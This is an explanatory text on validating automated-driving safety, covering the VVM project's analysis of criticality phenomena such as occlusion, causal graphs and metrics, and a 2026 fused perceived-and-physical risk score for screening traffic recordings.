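The German research project VVM (verification and validation methods) starts from the circumstances that make traffic dangerous rather than individual crashes. *Criticality Analysis as part of the VVMethods Safety Argumentation* (Neurohr, 2021) calls these circumstances criticality phenomena. Researchers first identify a possible phenomenon from expert knowledge or data, such as occlusion, where something blocks the view of another road user. They then check whether it is relevant, propose how it causes harm, and test that explanation with real data and simulations.

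The project searched a German database for urban accidents involving a passenger car and found that 2,701 of 12,394 (about 22%) were associated with occlusion. Neurohr takes this as a strong indication that occlusion is relevant. The project ranked other phenomena by frequency in the same way.

However, a phenomenon can rank near the top simply because it is common, so the ranking needs to be compared with ordinary driving. If something blocks the view during 5% of driving, an accident is about 5.3 times as likely with occlusion as without it, but if it does so during 30% of driving, an accident is only about 0.65 times as likely.

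Even a real association doesn't show that occlusion causes accidents. Parked cars block the view, but they are also common on busy streets with many pedestrians. The project therefore draws a causal graph, a diagram of which circumstances are assumed to influence which others, and uses criticality metrics to measure the effect. For example, engineers could simulate the same child running into the road with and without a parked van beside her. If the car detects her 1.5 seconds later with the van there, and the lowest TTC drops accordingly, the van caused the difference.

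This kind of finding stays valid longer than one from an automated search. A parked van will still hide a child after the network is retrained, but a list of gaps and sun angles at which the current network fails may be out of date. Engineers can also use the explanation to decide what to change, such as the car's speed beside parked vehicles. A safety case can include it as a claim with evidence, which suits the new UN rules.

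The approach depends on two assumptions, which Neurohr states explicitly. The number of phenomena must be manageable, and every relevant one must leave traces in the data as they grow. The project had listed 166 phenomena and analysed 116 of them in the accident database. Its edge cases are combinations of phenomena, and 166 phenomena give 13,695 pairs and about 750,000 groups of three. The second assumption is weaker for perception. No one would have learned from a database of human drivers' accidents that changing a pedestrian's label erases the record of her movement, as it did in Uber's software. A search that ran the complete software might have found this fault by chance.

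The two approaches complement each other fairly well. A causal analysis can identify parameters for the search, such as the position of the van, that an engineer thinking only of gaps and speeds would leave out. The search can then find the values at which a particular car fails. If it finds crashes that no known phenomenon explains, the researchers may have found a new phenomenon to add to their list.

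### Danger as a driver would feel it

Engineers can also search recordings of real traffic, where the scenarios are known to have happened. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks such recordings by a score that combines two kinds of risk. Perceived risk is modelled as a driver risk field, which represents how threatening each position around the car would seem to a driver and extends further ahead at higher speeds. Physical risk is an estimate of how severe a collision would be, based on the vehicles' outlines and kinetic energy.

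The combination could reveal scenarios that TTC misses. A truck that passes close to the centre line on a narrow road may never be on a collision course, but many drivers would feel threatened and have little room if it drifted. Calculating the risk for every frame is slow, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict it from a short stretch of recorded movement. On FLUID, a set of traffic recordings, the score had an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.5 for guessing. According to Xiong and colleagues, this was 9.1% better than an existing risk model.

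A screening score of this quality can help engineers decide which recordings to look at first, but not which to ignore. It might flag 70% of hazardous recordings and 25% of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 recordings were hazardous, engineers would receive 70 of them along with almost 25,000 false alarms.

The perceived risk also comes from a formula rather than from asking drivers about these recordings, so the network has learned to reproduce the predictions of a theory about what people fear. Because its inputs are a map and the positions, speeds and directions of road users, the score, like TTC, does not account for glare.
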